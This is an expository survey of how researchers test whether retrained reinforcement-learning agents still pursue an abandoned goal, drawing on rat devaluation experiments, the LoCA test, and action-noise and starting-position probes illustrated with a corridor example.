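Two studies of deep Q-learning tested whether an agent that has stopped going to an old goal will start going there again. Both used a simulated T-maze, in which the agent walks up a stem and turns into the left or right arm, and both based their design on experiments with rats. In *Global remapping emerges as the mechanism for renewal of context-dependent behavior* (Kappel and Cheng, 2025), the agent first learned to find a reward in the left arm under white light. For the next 200 trials the light was blue and there was no reward, and the agent stopped favouring the left arm. When the white light returned, still without any reward, the agent went left again, and this habit then faded slowly. If the light stayed white throughout, the agent did not go back to choosing the left arm.

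Kappel and Cheng also moved the reward to the right arm during the blue-light stage. The agents learned to go right, and when the white light came back they immediately went left. The reward had also returned to the left arm by then, so this version is weaker evidence that the old preference had survived. But the agents switched too quickly to have relearned to go left.

*Context-dependent extinction learning emerging from raw sensory inputs* (Walther, Diekmann et al., 2021) shows how the old choice is preserved. Either arm of the maze gave a small reward, but at first, under red light, the left arm gave a much larger one. The larger reward then stopped and the light turned white. Agents with a replay buffer of 5,000 steps gradually lost their preference for the left arm, but chose it 59 per cent more often once the red light returned. Agents with a buffer of only 150 steps learned the first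 task just as well, lost the preference faster, and did not regain it under the red light.

At the end of the first stage, the later layers of the network hardly distinguished between red and white light, which is why the agents initially kept going left under white light. During the second stage, the network kept training on rewarded left turns under red light, which were still in the large buffer, as well as on new left turns under white light that earned little. To fit both, it learned to treat the two lights differently, and it never had to unlearn going left under red light. Under a mixture of red and blue light, the old behaviour came back more weakly the less red the mixture contained.

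Kappel and Cheng found the same dependence on memory. When they restricted training to steps from the last five trials, the old choice did not return. Brown and Young's agents used PPO, which does not keep a buffer of old steps. The agents collected 256 steps at a time, trained on them and discarded them, so stored rewards cannot explain why they kept their old preferences. An old goal can therefore survive for at least two reasons. New training may never contradict it, or the agent may keep training on old examples.

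The T-maze results also show a limit of retraining with the old goal unrewarded. Going left without reward suppressed the old choice only under the light in which it happened. Suppose the corridor agent can see a lamp that is white while the reward is at cell 10 and blue after the reward moves to cell 0. The outdated examples in a large buffer then no longer conflict with the new ones, because the lamp color differs. The estimate for stepping right in cell 9 can stay at 1 under the white lamp while falling to its correct new value under the blue one. The agent could then walk to cell 0 from every cell while the lamp is blue, but return to cell 10 as soon as someone turns it white.

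## How do psychologists tell a habit from a goal, and does their test work on machines?

A retrained agent may keep an old preference that does not show in its reward, and psychologists face a similar problem with animals. A rat may press a lever because it expects food and wants it, which makes the behaviour goal-directed. Or the sight of the lever may trigger the pressing even if the rat no longer wants the food, which makes it a habit. As long as the rat is hungry and the lever delivers food, both kinds of pressing look the same.

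### Making the food worthless

Psychologists tell a habit from a goal with outcome devaluation, which changes how much an animal wants a food. In a 1981 experiment, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for food pellets. Then, away from the lever, they let some of the rats eat pellets and injected them with lithium chloride, which made them ill and put them off the pellets. When the rats had the lever again, the researchers delivered no food and counted the presses. Rats that disliked the pellets pressed less than rats that still liked them.

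Pressing the lever had never made these rats ill. To press less, they had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that the pellets are bad.

The test has to withhold the food because otherwise a rat acting only from habit could also learn to stop. It would press, receive a pellet it disliked, and press less the next time. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* reports an example. After devaluation, rats kept pressing in the test without food, although they went to the food tray less often, which shows they no longer wanted it. When pressing delivered the food again, one group pressed less, but another group, which had received a drug that blocks a type of dopamine receptor, kept pressing.

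Some experiments use two levers. In *Dynamic responses of striatal cholinergic interneurons control behavioral flexibility*, rats learned to press one lever for food pellets and another for sugar water. They then had an hour of free access to one of the two, which left them with little appetite for it, followed by ten minutes with both levers and no rewards. If $N_v$ is the number of presses on the lever for the reward the rat still wants, and $N_d$ the number on the other, the devaluation index is

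$$\frac{N_v - N_d}{N_v + N_d}$$

A rat that presses the lever for the still-valued reward 30 times and the lever for the devalued reward 10 times scores 0.5, while a rat that ignores the devaluation scores about 0. A tired rat presses both levers less, but its score need not change. The experiment repeats the test the next day with the other reward devalued, so a preference for one lever cancels out.

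Freezing a machine's weights serves the same purpose as withholding the food, because it stops the agent from learning from what it finds. An agent with a memory may still turn back during an episode after finding cell 10 empty, so we need to record where it goes first.

### More training does not always make a habit

Behaviour generally starts out goal-directed and becomes more habitual with practice. *Navigation through the complex world* (Mugan, Amemiya and colleagues, 2023) reviews experiments in which extensively trained animals kept performing an action after its reward had lost its value. Extended training often makes animals insensitive to devaluation in this way, but their actions remain sensitive to it when experimenters disrupt a brain region called the dorsolateral striatum.

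There are exceptions. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* tested rats that pressed a lever for alcohol, once after 50 training sessions and again after at least 100. Both times, they pressed less if they had just had alcohol. Some rats became less sensitive between the tests, and others more sensitive. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* describes a form of learning that starts out insensitive to devaluation.

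Researchers have also had trouble producing habits in people. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) discusses five failed attempts by Sanne de Wit and colleagues to produce them in healthy people through overtraining, meaning training far beyond what learning requires. The length of training alone therefore does not show whether a behaviour is a habit.

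### Stored values and planning

Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan connected this distinction to reinforcement learning in 2005. They proposed that habits come from model-free learning, which stores the value of each action, while goal-directed actions come from model-based learning, which works out those values when needed from a model of where actions lead. They also proposed that the brain relies on whichever system's estimates are less uncertain. A model makes better use of limited experience, but stored values become reliable with long training, which would explain why practice produces habits.

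A model-free agent in the corridor behaves like an overtrained rat. Suppose it has a table of action values and has learned to reach cell 10. The designer removes the reward, puts the agent in cell 9 and ends each episode when it enters cell 10. As in the earlier example, three steps into the empty cell lower the value of stepping right in cell 9 below that of stepping left. No other value in the table changes. If the designer then freezes the table and starts the agent in cell 5, it walks right to cell 9 and then moves back and forth between cells 8 and 9.

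A model-based agent stores where each action leads and what reward each cell gives. If the designer changes the stored rewards so that cell 10 gives 0 and cell 0 gives 1, the agent can recalculate every value. In cell 5, stepping left now has a value of 0.656 and stepping right 0.531, so the agent turns round at once.

If the agent learns only that cell 10 is empty, all its values become zero and it has no reason to go either way. A devaluation test therefore shows whether an agent gives up the old goal. To reach the new one, the agent also needs to know where it is and have a model of the left half of the corridor, which it may lack if it has always started in cell 5 and walked right.

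In 2019, Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig challenged the view that habits consist of stored values. They proposed that repetition alone strengthens a habit, whether or not the action earns anything. In the corridor, every walk to an empty cell 10 would weaken a habit based on values but strengthen one based on repetition. A devaluation test can't distinguish the two, because either habit would make the agent keep going right. Q-learning and PPO update using rewards and value estimates, so we know that repetition alone doesn't form their habits, but this doesn't tell us how animals form theirs.

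An animal may also combine planning and habit. Mugan and colleagues describe theories in which the animal plans which sequence of actions to start, then completes it automatically. A corridor agent of this kind could choose in cell 5 between "run to the right end" and "run to the left end". If it learned in cell 5 that cell 10 was empty, it could choose the left end, but if it learned this on the way right, in cell 7, it might still finish the run. The result of a devaluation test can therefore depend on when the agent gets the information.

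### An agent can pass without planning

Some agents give up a devalued goal without planning at all. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, review one way to do this, the successor representation. The agent stores how often it expects to enter each cell in future, counting later visits less. For a policy $\pi$, the entry for cell $s'$ when starting from cell $s$ is

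$$M^{\pi}(s,s') = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{1}[s_{t+1}=s'] \,\middle|\, s_0=s\right]$$

where the term in brackets is 1 if the agent enters $s'$ on that step and 0 otherwise. The agent stores the reward for entering each cell separately, in a list $r$. The value of every cell is then

$$V = Mr$$

If the corridor agent has always gone right, its entries for cell 5 are as follows.

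| Cell entered | 0 to 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected discounted visits from cell 5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

With a reward of 1 in cell 10, cell 5 has a value of 0.66. If the agent learns that cell 10 is empty, the value of cell 5 falls to zero at once, without updates to the cells in between. If the reward moves to cell 8, the value correctly becomes 0.81.

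But if the reward moves to cell 0, every cell has a value of zero, even if the agent knows where the reward is. Going right never leads to cell 0, so the agent's representation gives that cell no weight. If the agent keeps separate entries for each first action, it will step left from cell 1, but in cells 2 to 9 both actions still have a value of zero.

The table compares the three kinds of agent, all starting in cell 5. The planner and the successor-representation agent have information about the new rewards, while the agent with stored action values cannot use that information.

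| Agent | Cell 10 is empty | Cell 8 has the reward | Cell 0 has the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored action values | Goes to cell 10 | Reaches cell 8 on its way right | Goes to cell 10 |
| Successor representation of "go right" | No preferred direction | Reaches cell 8 | No preferred direction |
| Planner with a full model | No preferred direction | Reaches cell 8 | Reaches cell 0 |

Emptying cell 10 distinguishes the agent with stored values from the other two. Moving the reward to cell 8 doesn't distinguish any of the three, and only moving it to cell 0 distinguishes the planner from the agent with the successor representation.

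The agent could relearn its successor representation under a new policy, using updates similar to those for action values. It could also store a successor representation for each of several policies and follow the policy with the highest value. If it had stored one for "go left", it could find cell 0 immediately.

### The LoCA test

Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) turned the psychologists' approach into a test for reinforcement-learning agents in *The LoCA Regret* (LoCA stands for local change adaptation). The test changes the reward in one place, lets the agent experience only the area around that place, and then checks whether the agent behaves differently elsewhere.

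In a corridor version, the reward would be 4 in cell 10 and 2 in cell 0. The agent trains from starting positions throughout the corridor, so it has a chance to learn about both ends. Then the reward in cell 10 drops to 1, and the agent trains only from cell 9, where a one-way door stops it from returning to cell 8. The best action in cells 2 to 8 has changed from right to left, but the agent has not revisited any of those cells.

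An agent that relies on a table of action values fails this test. Its estimate for stepping right in cell 9 falls from 4 to 1, but its estimate in cell 8 stays at 3.6, so it still steps right from cell 8. An agent that plans with an accurate model can work out the new best action in every cell.

In the original test, the agent then trained throughout the environment. Van Seijen and colleagues paused this training at regular intervals, started the agent near the middle and measured the fraction of episodes $f_i$ in which it reached the better goal in time. With $\Delta$ training steps between measurements, the LoCA regret is

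$$\sum_i (1-f_i)\,\Delta$$

An agent that goes to the better goal from the start has zero regret. The table shows results from a 25-by-4 grid.

| Method | LoCA regret, in thousands of steps |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | 39.5 |
| Sarsa(λ), another model-free method | 14.9 |
| One-step model, updating only the current cell's value | 1.7 |
| Two-step model | 24.9 |
| Five-step model | 34.8 |
| One-step model with full planning | 0 |

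The full planner still had zero regret when it learned ten times more slowly, or when irrelevant information made its state space five times larger. The test can therefore detect planning even in an agent that learns slowly.

The multi-step models did badly because they predict where the agent will be several steps later if it keeps following its policy, so their predictions, like the successor representation, reflect the old behaviour. When the agents learned the task from scratch, the five-step model did better than the one-step version that updates only the current cell. Good performance on a single task therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will adapt.

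Van Seijen and colleagues also tested MuZero, a model-based system which then held the best results on Atari games, on a version of Mountain Car with two goals. MuZero adapted better than Sarsa(λ), with a lowest regret of about 2,200 steps compared with 7,300, but not as well as a full planner. Wan and colleagues attribute the shortfall partly to MuZero updating its values only for states it visits.

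### Which model-based agents pass?

In the experiments described earlier, where the better of two rewards dropped from 4 to 1, Wan and colleagues used a revised version of LoCA. They objected that the original regret measure depends on further training throughout the environment. Any agent can learn from that training, and better exploration can speed up the learning without planning. They therefore tested agents with frozen weights from starting positions across the whole environment, while still training them only in the area around the change. An agent passed if it came close to the best possible return both before and after the reward changed.

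DreamerV2 failed because of the replay-buffer problems described earlier. PlaNet, which uses its model to search for good action sequences, failed in the same way. Wan and colleagues got a simpler agent to pass. It used a linear model whose features each responded to only a few states, so learning about one place hardly affected the others. A neural-network version of the same agent failed.

Despite these failures, deep model-based agents can adapt. PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a deep version of the simpler agent passed when they used the selective replay buffer designed by Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues. In one grid world, agents with large ordinary buffers also came close to the best return for a while, and a single test during that period would have made them look adaptive. They then got worse as they lost their old records of the other goal.

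Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, made agents adapt faster by giving each part of the environment its own reward predictor. When the agent detects an unexpected reward in one part, it discards its old records for that part and retrains only that part's predictor. The method also worked when rewards were noisy and the floor around the changed goal became slippery. To divide the environment into parts, the agent explored randomly and grouped states with similar rewards, which may be harder in larger environments.

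Having a model also doesn't help if the agent never sees evidence of the change. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes how DreamerV2 kept taking a longer route to the goal after a better route became available. The old route still reached the goal, and because the agent kept repeating it, its model and the imagined experience from which it learned its policy stayed the same.

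*Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026) finds that discarding old data can help DreamerV3, a later version of the agent, after a sudden change in a simulated robot's physics. Cutting the buffer from about 150,000 steps to 10,000 helped when the change was severe enough to make the old data obsolete. The experiment changed the effects of the agent's actions but not the reward, so it shows less about abandoning an old goal.

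LoCA is a deliberately narrow test. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) points out that passing it does not show that an agent has a general ability to revise outdated knowledge while keeping what is still true. The test also gives the agent experience of the changed reward, so it does not measure whether the agent would have found the change by itself.

### Changing the start and moving the goal again

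Starting an agent somewhere new can show whether it has learned more than one route, but only if the agents we want to tell apart would act differently there. Starting the retrained corridor agent in cell 8 can expose an old tendency to go right, but starting it in cell 4 would not.

In *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026) tried both kinds of change in simulated 10-by-10 grids. Some agents learned alone, while others also learned from watching an expert. After ten episodes, the researchers removed the expert and either swapped two rewards, moved the starting positions by one cell or changed nothing else. Moving the starting positions hardly affected the agents that had learned alone. After the reward swap, all the model-based agents recovered.

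A drop in reward after the swap was a poor guide to how flexible an agent was. The only agent whose reward didn't drop at first was a model-free one that had learned alone. It explored more than most of the others, but often settled for a lower reward. Another model-free agent, which had learned by copying the expert's moves, did very badly after the swap. But it did just as badly when the rewards stayed the same, so losing the expert was enough to explain its failure.

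Moving the goal repeatedly can show whether an agent adapts each time or has only learned one new destination. Mugan and colleagues describe a maze in which rats get food for turning left, turning right or alternating, depending on a rule that changes without warning. With practice, the rats settle into a fixed path. After a change, their paths become variable again and they hesitate at the junction, looking one way and then the other, until they learn the new rule and return to a fixed path.

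*Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) introduces similar tests for machines, including two in which the rewards flip, one with a spacecraft and two landing pads and the other with two boxes in a room. Agents that gradually forgot old values had the best average rank across these and other changing environments, but their lead over PPO was small and not statistically significant.

Moving the goal back can also show what an agent has kept from earlier training. If the corridor's goal moves from cell 10 to cell 0 and then returns to cell 10, the agent may relearn its old route quickly. To tell whether the first stage of training is responsible, we can compare it with an agent that trained only on cell 0 before the goal moved to cell 10. Both should reach cell 0 equally well before the final move. If the agent with the earlier experience learns faster, it has probably kept something useful, which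 could be a preference for cell 10 or a better representation of the corridor.

### Why the agent keeps going

Schulz and Scheuber propose using devaluation experiments on AI agents to study compulsive behaviour. The idea builds on an experiment by Claire Gillan and colleagues, in which patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder kept responding for worthless outcomes more often than healthy people did. The patients also knew less about which response brought which outcome. They might have kept responding because their habits were too strong, or because they knew too little to make a goal-directed choice.

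Schulz and Scheuber suggest training one copy of an agent briefly and an identical copy for much longer. The experimenter then makes the outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent, and tests both copies without feedback. They have not yet run the experiment, but the two explanations lead to different predictions.

| Test | Weak goal-directed control | Excessive habit |
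|---|---|---|
| Compare brief and long training | The agent persists after both | The agent persists only after long training |
| Ask which outcome each response brings | The agent knows little | The agent knows |
| Silence the pathway from cue to response | The agent still persists | The agent stops |

They warn that behaviour alone does little to narrow down the explanation, because an agent can solve a simple devaluation task in many ways. A language model may also reproduce the expected pattern because it has read descriptions of habits, so they recommend comparing it with a copy that reads an account of the training without going through it.

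They therefore rely most on silencing the pathway from cue to response, which requires an agent whose habitual and goal-directed parts can be told apart. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents* (Bao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one component retrieves habits, another plans, and a third weighs their proposals. An experimenter could silence its habits by setting their weight to zero. An ordinary policy network has no component dedicated to habits, so an experimenter would first have to find out whether any part of it plays that role.

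## What does adding random noise to the agent's actions reveal?

Another way to test a retrained agent is to leave the goal where it is and add action noise, which means replacing some of the agent's chosen actions with random ones. An agent that is heading for cell 0 should still get there from wherever the noise puts it, by another route if necessary, but an agent that has learned only one route may do something quite different once it leaves that route.

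In *The Principles of Psychology, Volume 1* (1890), the psychologist William James took the pursuit of a fixed goal by varying means as a sign of a mind. He compared iron filings drawn to a magnet with Romeo drawn to Juliet. If a card covers the magnet, the filings press against the card and stay there, whereas Romeo finds a way round or over a wall that separates him from Juliet.

In the 1970s William T. Powers, an engineer who applied control theory to psychology, based a procedure called the test for the controlled variable on a similar idea. The experimenter guesses which quantity a system controls, applies a disturbance that should change it, and checks whether the system cancels the effect. If the quantity changes as much as it would without resistance, the guess was wrong.

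*The ground of optimization*, an essay by Alex Flint, similarly defines an optimizing system as one that moves predictably towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a broad region, even if something disturbs it on the way. The essay calls this region the basin of optimization. We already know the retrained corridor agent reaches cell 0 from cell 5. Noise can help us find out how far the basin extends beyond the agent's usual route.

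### Three agents that all reach cell 0

We can also add random noise to the actions of the three retrained agents we distinguished earlier by changing the starting cell, this time with their weights frozen. Agent A replays five steps to the left and then stops, B steps left in cells 1 to 5 but still steps right in cells 6 to 10, and C steps left in every cell.

Suppose the experimenter moves each agent one step to the right before it acts, so that it begins in cell 6. A takes its five steps and stops in cell 1. B walks to cell 10, the old goal. C reaches cell 0 in six steps. In Powers's terms, only C controls where it ends up, because it cancels the push. The push moves A's end point by one cell and B's by ten.

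If the pushes are random, the success rate may not distinguish A from B. Two random steps from cell 5 leave an agent in cell 5 half the time and in cells 3 and 7 a quarter of the time each. C succeeds from all three cells. A and B both succeed from cells 3 and 5 and fail from cell 7, so each has a success rate of 75 per cent. The cells where their failed runs end do distinguish them, because A ends in cell 2 and B in cell 10.

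| Random steps before the agent takes over | A and B reach cell 0 | A's failures end in | B's failures end in | C reaches cell 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Cell 1 | Cell 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 75% | Cell 2 | Cell 10 | 100% |
| 3 | 50% | Cell 1 or 3 | Cell 10 | 100% |
| 4 | 69% | Cell 2 or 4 | Cell 10 | 100% |
| 10 | 62% | Cells 1 to 5 | Cell 10 | 100% |

The success rate goes up and down because a short burst with an odd number of steps can't leave the agent in cell 5. A and B have the same rate in every row, since both succeed whenever the burst leaves them in cell 5 or further left. Running more episodes would not distinguish A from B, but looking at where the failed episodes end does.

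The experimenter can also keep the noise on for the whole episode. If random actions replace 20 per cent of the agent's choices, half of the replacements match the agent's choice, so 10 per cent of its steps go the wrong way. The table shows which end of the corridor each agent reaches first, assuming that A's run ends after its fifth step.

| Actions replaced | Agent | New goal first | Old goal first | Neither |
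|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | A | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| 20% | B | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| 20% | C | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | A | 24% | 0% | 76% |
| 50% | B | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| 50% | C | Over 99% | Under 1% | 0% |

If we compare only success rates, B looks much better than A, even though B is the only one of the three that still goes to the old goal. Too much noise hides the differences between agents. When every action is random, B and C behave identically. Each reaches the new goal first in about 45 per cent of episodes, the old goal first in another 45 per cent, and neither in the rest.

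### Running the test on a trained agent

The weights must stay frozen during the test. Otherwise the noise acts as exploration, and B could learn to step left in cell 6 while the experimenter is measuring what it does there.

A burst of random actions is the easiest kind of noise to interpret, because the agent chooses every action after the burst. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee et al., 2018) calls this method "k off-policy actions". The random actions can put the agent in an off-policy state, which is one it could reach but doesn't reach by following its own policy. In the paper's experiments, agents played the Atari game Amidar for between 100 and 900 steps, were forced to take 10 or 20 random actions, and then regained control.

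Witty and colleagues warn that the episode must not end during the burst. In the corridor, 11 per cent of ten-step bursts from cell 5 reach cell 0 before the agent chooses an action. The 62 per cent in the first table includes these episodes, but a real test should discard them.

The experimenter should also vary when the burst happens. After three undisturbed steps, the corridor agent is in cell 2, and B would need four steps to the right to reach cell 6, so a burst of two random steps at that point can never expose B, though it makes A fail a quarter of the time.

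Timing also mattered in a robot experiment that moved the target instead of disturbing the actions. In *Dynamic Manipulation with World-Action Models via Counterfactual Planning* (2026), a simulated robot grasped the object in 95.77 per cent of trials when the object moved before the robot did, but in 19.58 per cent when the object moved after the robot had taken 48 actions. The robot reliably grasped stationary objects in the same places, so its response to the move depended on how far it had already gone.

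Testing several noise levels, including zero, shows where performance starts to change. *The Indoor-Training Effect* (2024) does this with agents trained on Pac-Man grids without noise, testing them at four noise levels, from none to a standard deviation of 1. Its noise affects how the environment responds rather than the agent's choices, but the same design works for action noise. Some levels should exceed the random exploration in retraining, because the agent has already practised recovering from smaller disturbances.

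The record of each episode should include whether the agent reached the new or the old goal first, or neither, as in a conflict test, and where it ended up. *MAP* (2026) separates success from persistence in a similar way. It moves objects while an agent is carrying out a task, then measures how often the agent completes the task and how often it tries any other location. An agent that searches elsewhere without finding the object has failed the task but has not persisted at the old location.

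Three other agents should take the same test. A purely random agent shows how often luck leads to each goal. An agent trained only on the old goal shows whether an agent heading for cell 10 can reach it despite the noise. With 20 per cent noise, an agent that always steps right nearly always reaches cell 10.

The remaining comparison is with a fresh agent trained only on the new goal. As before, the retrained agent's visits to cell 10 count only where they exceed the fresh agent's rate, and that excess is the evidence that it still pursues the old goal.

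Detecting rare visits to the old goal takes many episodes. If an agent goes to cell 10 in 1 per cent of episodes, the chance of seeing no such visit is 37 per cent in 100 episodes and about 5 per cent in 300. The test should also cover agents retrained with several random seeds.

### Repeating actions instead of randomizing them

Random actions can be disruptive in games where a single wrong move is fatal. Machado and colleagues therefore proposed a gentler form of noise for Atari games, called sticky actions. If the agent chooses action $a_t$ at step $t$, the game executes

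$$A_t = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma \\ a_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma \end{cases}$$

where $\varsigma$ is the stickiness, which they set to 0.25. In Q\*bert, for example, the player hops around a pyramid and loses a life by jumping off the edge. A random action at the edge can be fatal. With sticky actions, the agent can choose to do nothing shortly before it lands there, so a repeated action is unlikely to carry it over.

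Sticky actions may barely disturb an agent in the corridor. From cell 5, A, B and C choose "left" at every step, so repeating the previous choice changes nothing, except possibly on the first step if the environment treats "stay" as the action before it. In that case, with a stickiness of 0.25, A loses a step a quarter of the time and stops in cell 1. B and C still reach cell 0 in every episode, so sticky actions can reveal that an agent is replaying a sequence, but not that it is pursuing the old goal.

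### What noise has exposed

No published study seems to have applied action noise to agents retrained on a moved goal. The closest is *Chaos-based reinforcement learning with TD3*, which moves a goal and retrains the agent, but its noisy test run used an agent whose goal had not moved. In the same paper, an agent was started from two points 0.002 apart on each axis. Partway through training, the two paths separated but both still ended at the goal. We would hope to see this pattern after a disturbance, but the goal had not moved in this test either.

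The other evidence also comes from agents whose goal stayed the same, so it can show how well noise detects memorized or narrow behaviour, but not how often that behaviour includes a preference for an old goal.

Machado and colleagues compared DQN with the Brute, the algorithm that repeats the best sequence of actions it has found. The table gives both algorithms' average scores with and without sticky actions.

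| Game | Brute, no noise | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no noise | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute lost most of its score in every game, while DQN's scores changed little. Because the noise was on while the algorithms were learning, these results show that the Brute could not learn to play well in noisy games, not what noise does to a sequence it had already learned.

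Machado and colleagues also reproduce results from a 2015 study by Matthew Hausknecht and Peter Stone. The study compared two versions of an agent, one that memorized its way through Atari games and one that trained with random disturbances. The memorizing version did better without noise but significantly worse under several kinds of mild noise.

Witty and colleagues tested agents that respond to what they see. They used Amidar, a game in which the player earns points by moving along the lines of a grid while avoiding enemies. Their agent, an improved version of DQN, played well from the usual start but often made poor decisions in situations that differed only slightly from familiar ones.

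Changes to the game that no sequence of actions could have produced harmed the agent more than bursts of random actions did, and its episodes were consistently shorter after them. The agent failed worst when the player started in a random place or when some of the lines were already filled in. It then mostly stood still, and often the episode ended before it had completed a single line.

Those boards were not much harder to play. Witty and colleagues trained separate agents on them, and these earned 90 per cent of the normal reward with random starts and 77 per cent with lines filled in. This comparison matters because a low score is sometimes due to the test rather than the agent. When they removed enemies from the board, even an agent trained that way earned only 14 per cent of the normal reward.

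They also compared the agent's value estimates with the rewards it went on to collect. The errors were small and went in both directions on its usual path, but the agent always overestimated in off-policy and altered states. The same comparison could help in the corridor. If B still assigns cell 6 its old value of 0.73 but then walks to cell 10 and collects nothing, its estimate is too high by 0.73. C correctly estimates cell 6 at 0.59, the return it earns from there. An overestimate alone would not identify the old goal, because the Amidar agent overestimated even though no goal had moved.

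### Memorized mazes that noise did not expose

Sticky actions worked against the Brute, but Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) found in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that sticky actions do not always expose memorization. They trained actor-critic agents to collect good objects and avoid bad ones in small mazes, where the best possible score was 2.1. Agents trained on only ten mazes scored 2.1 in those mazes but about −0.1 in new ones. Agents trained on 10,000 mazes scored 2.1 in both.

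Zhang and colleagues then put the agents back in their training mazes with sticky actions. The agents that had memorized ten mazes still scored well, even at a stickiness of 0.99, when the environment almost always repeated the previous action. They scored almost the same as the agents trained on 10,000 mazes, so the test could not be used to distinguish the two groups.

An agent can recover from random noise in its actions and still fail from a new starting position. One agent trained on ten mazes tried to move right, but the environment repeated its previous action and moved it up. The agent stepped back down and tried again, so it was clearly choosing actions based on its position, unlike the Brute. But when Zhang and colleagues started it somewhere else in the same maze, it stayed trapped in a corner for all 200 steps. They think it could recover from small deviations because its own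 random choices had taken it to the same or similar positions during training.

A harsher version of sticky actions repeats the action that the environment last executed instead of the one the agent last chose, so a single action can persist for many steps. At a stickiness of 0.99, the agents mostly stood still because the environment kept repeating the initial "stay". All of them failed, including the good ones, so this version was no better at telling them apart.

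Exploration during retraining could hide an old goal in the same way. Whenever a random step takes the corridor agent into cell 6, the agent has a chance to learn to step left there. Suppose it has learned to step left in cells 6 to 8 and now steps right only in cells 9 and 10. With 20 per cent noise, it would reach cell 9 before cell 0 in about one episode in 6,600. If the experimenter starts it in cell 9, it steps right immediately.

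Researchers disagree about whether adding noise or varying the starting position is a better test. Machado and colleagues prefer sticky actions, partly because an algorithm like the Brute still performs well if only the starting position varies. Everything after the start remains predictable, so the algorithm can learn a sequence of actions for each position. They also say that suitable starting positions are hard to create in Atari games. Zhang and colleagues prefer random starts in their mazes, where they are easy to create and disturb the agent more than noise does.

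The groups disagree partly because they wanted to detect different things. If the experimenter can choose where a frozen agent starts, new starting positions test more directly whether it still prefers its old goal in places it no longer visits. Noise is more useful when the experimenter can't place the agent freely, as with many physical robots.

### Adding noise to the training

Noise can also change what an agent learns. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) trained PPO agents on 500 levels of CoinRun and tested them on new levels. Agents trained without extra noise completed about 99 per cent of the training levels but only 80 per cent of the new ones.

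They then replaced some of the agents' actions with random ones during training. In separate runs, they increased PPO's bonus for keeping the policy random. Both methods slowed learning, so they doubled the training time to 512 million steps. Each method improved performance on new levels more than any standard remedy for overfitting they tried, such as penalizing large weights or covering parts of the image.

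Zhang and colleagues had less success with noise during training. Random starts slightly improved scores in new mazes, and adding sticky actions made hardly any further difference. The agents could still memorize mazes with random rewards. The studies used different games and kinds of noise, and Cobbe and colleagues expected the benefit to vary substantially between environments.

The CoinRun result does not show that noise teaches an agent the intended goal. The coin was at the far right in the test levels too, so an agent that had only learned to go right could score as well as one that had learned to get the coin.

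In the corridor, noise during retraining would take the agent into cells 6 to 9 more often, helping it unlearn its old choices there. But an agent trained with 20 per cent noise should also do well when tested with the same amount, even if it still steps to the right in the few cells it hardly reached. To detect those remaining errors, the experimenter has to use stronger noise or start the agent in those cells.

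### When noise changes the score for other reasons

An agent may succeed under noise by luck. A random agent reaches cell 0 first in about 45 per cent of episodes, so doing so in 50 per cent of very noisy episodes is little evidence of learning. Luck is a greater problem when the new goal is near where the burst begins or is easy to reach by accident.

An agent may also fail for reasons unrelated to its goal. Zhang and colleagues describe a case in which a sticky action pushed an agent trained on 10,000 mazes into an object that took away a point. The agent collected everything else correctly but still scored well below the maximum. They expected such accidents to affect all agents about equally often, so comparisons between agents would be fair even if the scores were too low. That assumption may fail if one agent's route passes closer to danger than another's.

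*MDP Playground* (2019) gives another reason not to assume that an agent with a lower score has learned less. Noise of only 0.02 in the environment's responses clearly reduced the reward during training across several algorithms, but evaluation runs showed that the agents had learned well.

Noise can also change which route is best. Suppose a goal is four steps away along a ledge or eight steps away by a safe path. With a discount of 0.9, the short route has a return of $0.9^3 = 0.729$ and the long one $0.9^7 = 0.478$. If noise gives every step on the ledge a 10 per cent chance of a fall, the agent survives all four steps 66 per cent of the time, which lowers the short route's expected return to 0.478 as well. If we ignore the delays that noise causes on the safe path, any more noise makes that path the better choice.

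An agent trained without noise would take the ledge and often fall, which could look like a failure to pursue the goal. An agent trained with noise might start along the safe path and seem to be heading somewhere else. We need to record each agent's path for the whole episode, because the first few steps could mislead us about both agents.

Noise can even raise the score. Suppose an agent steps left in every cell except cell 3, where it steps right. In a greedy evaluation, the agent always takes the action it rates highest. It walks from cell 5 to cell 3, then moves back and forth between cells 3 and 4 until time runs out, and scores zero. With 20 per cent noise, a random step usually carries it past cell 3 eventually, and it reaches cell 0 in 85 per cent of episodes. The agent had learned nearly all of the new route, but one wrong action reduced its greedy score to zero.

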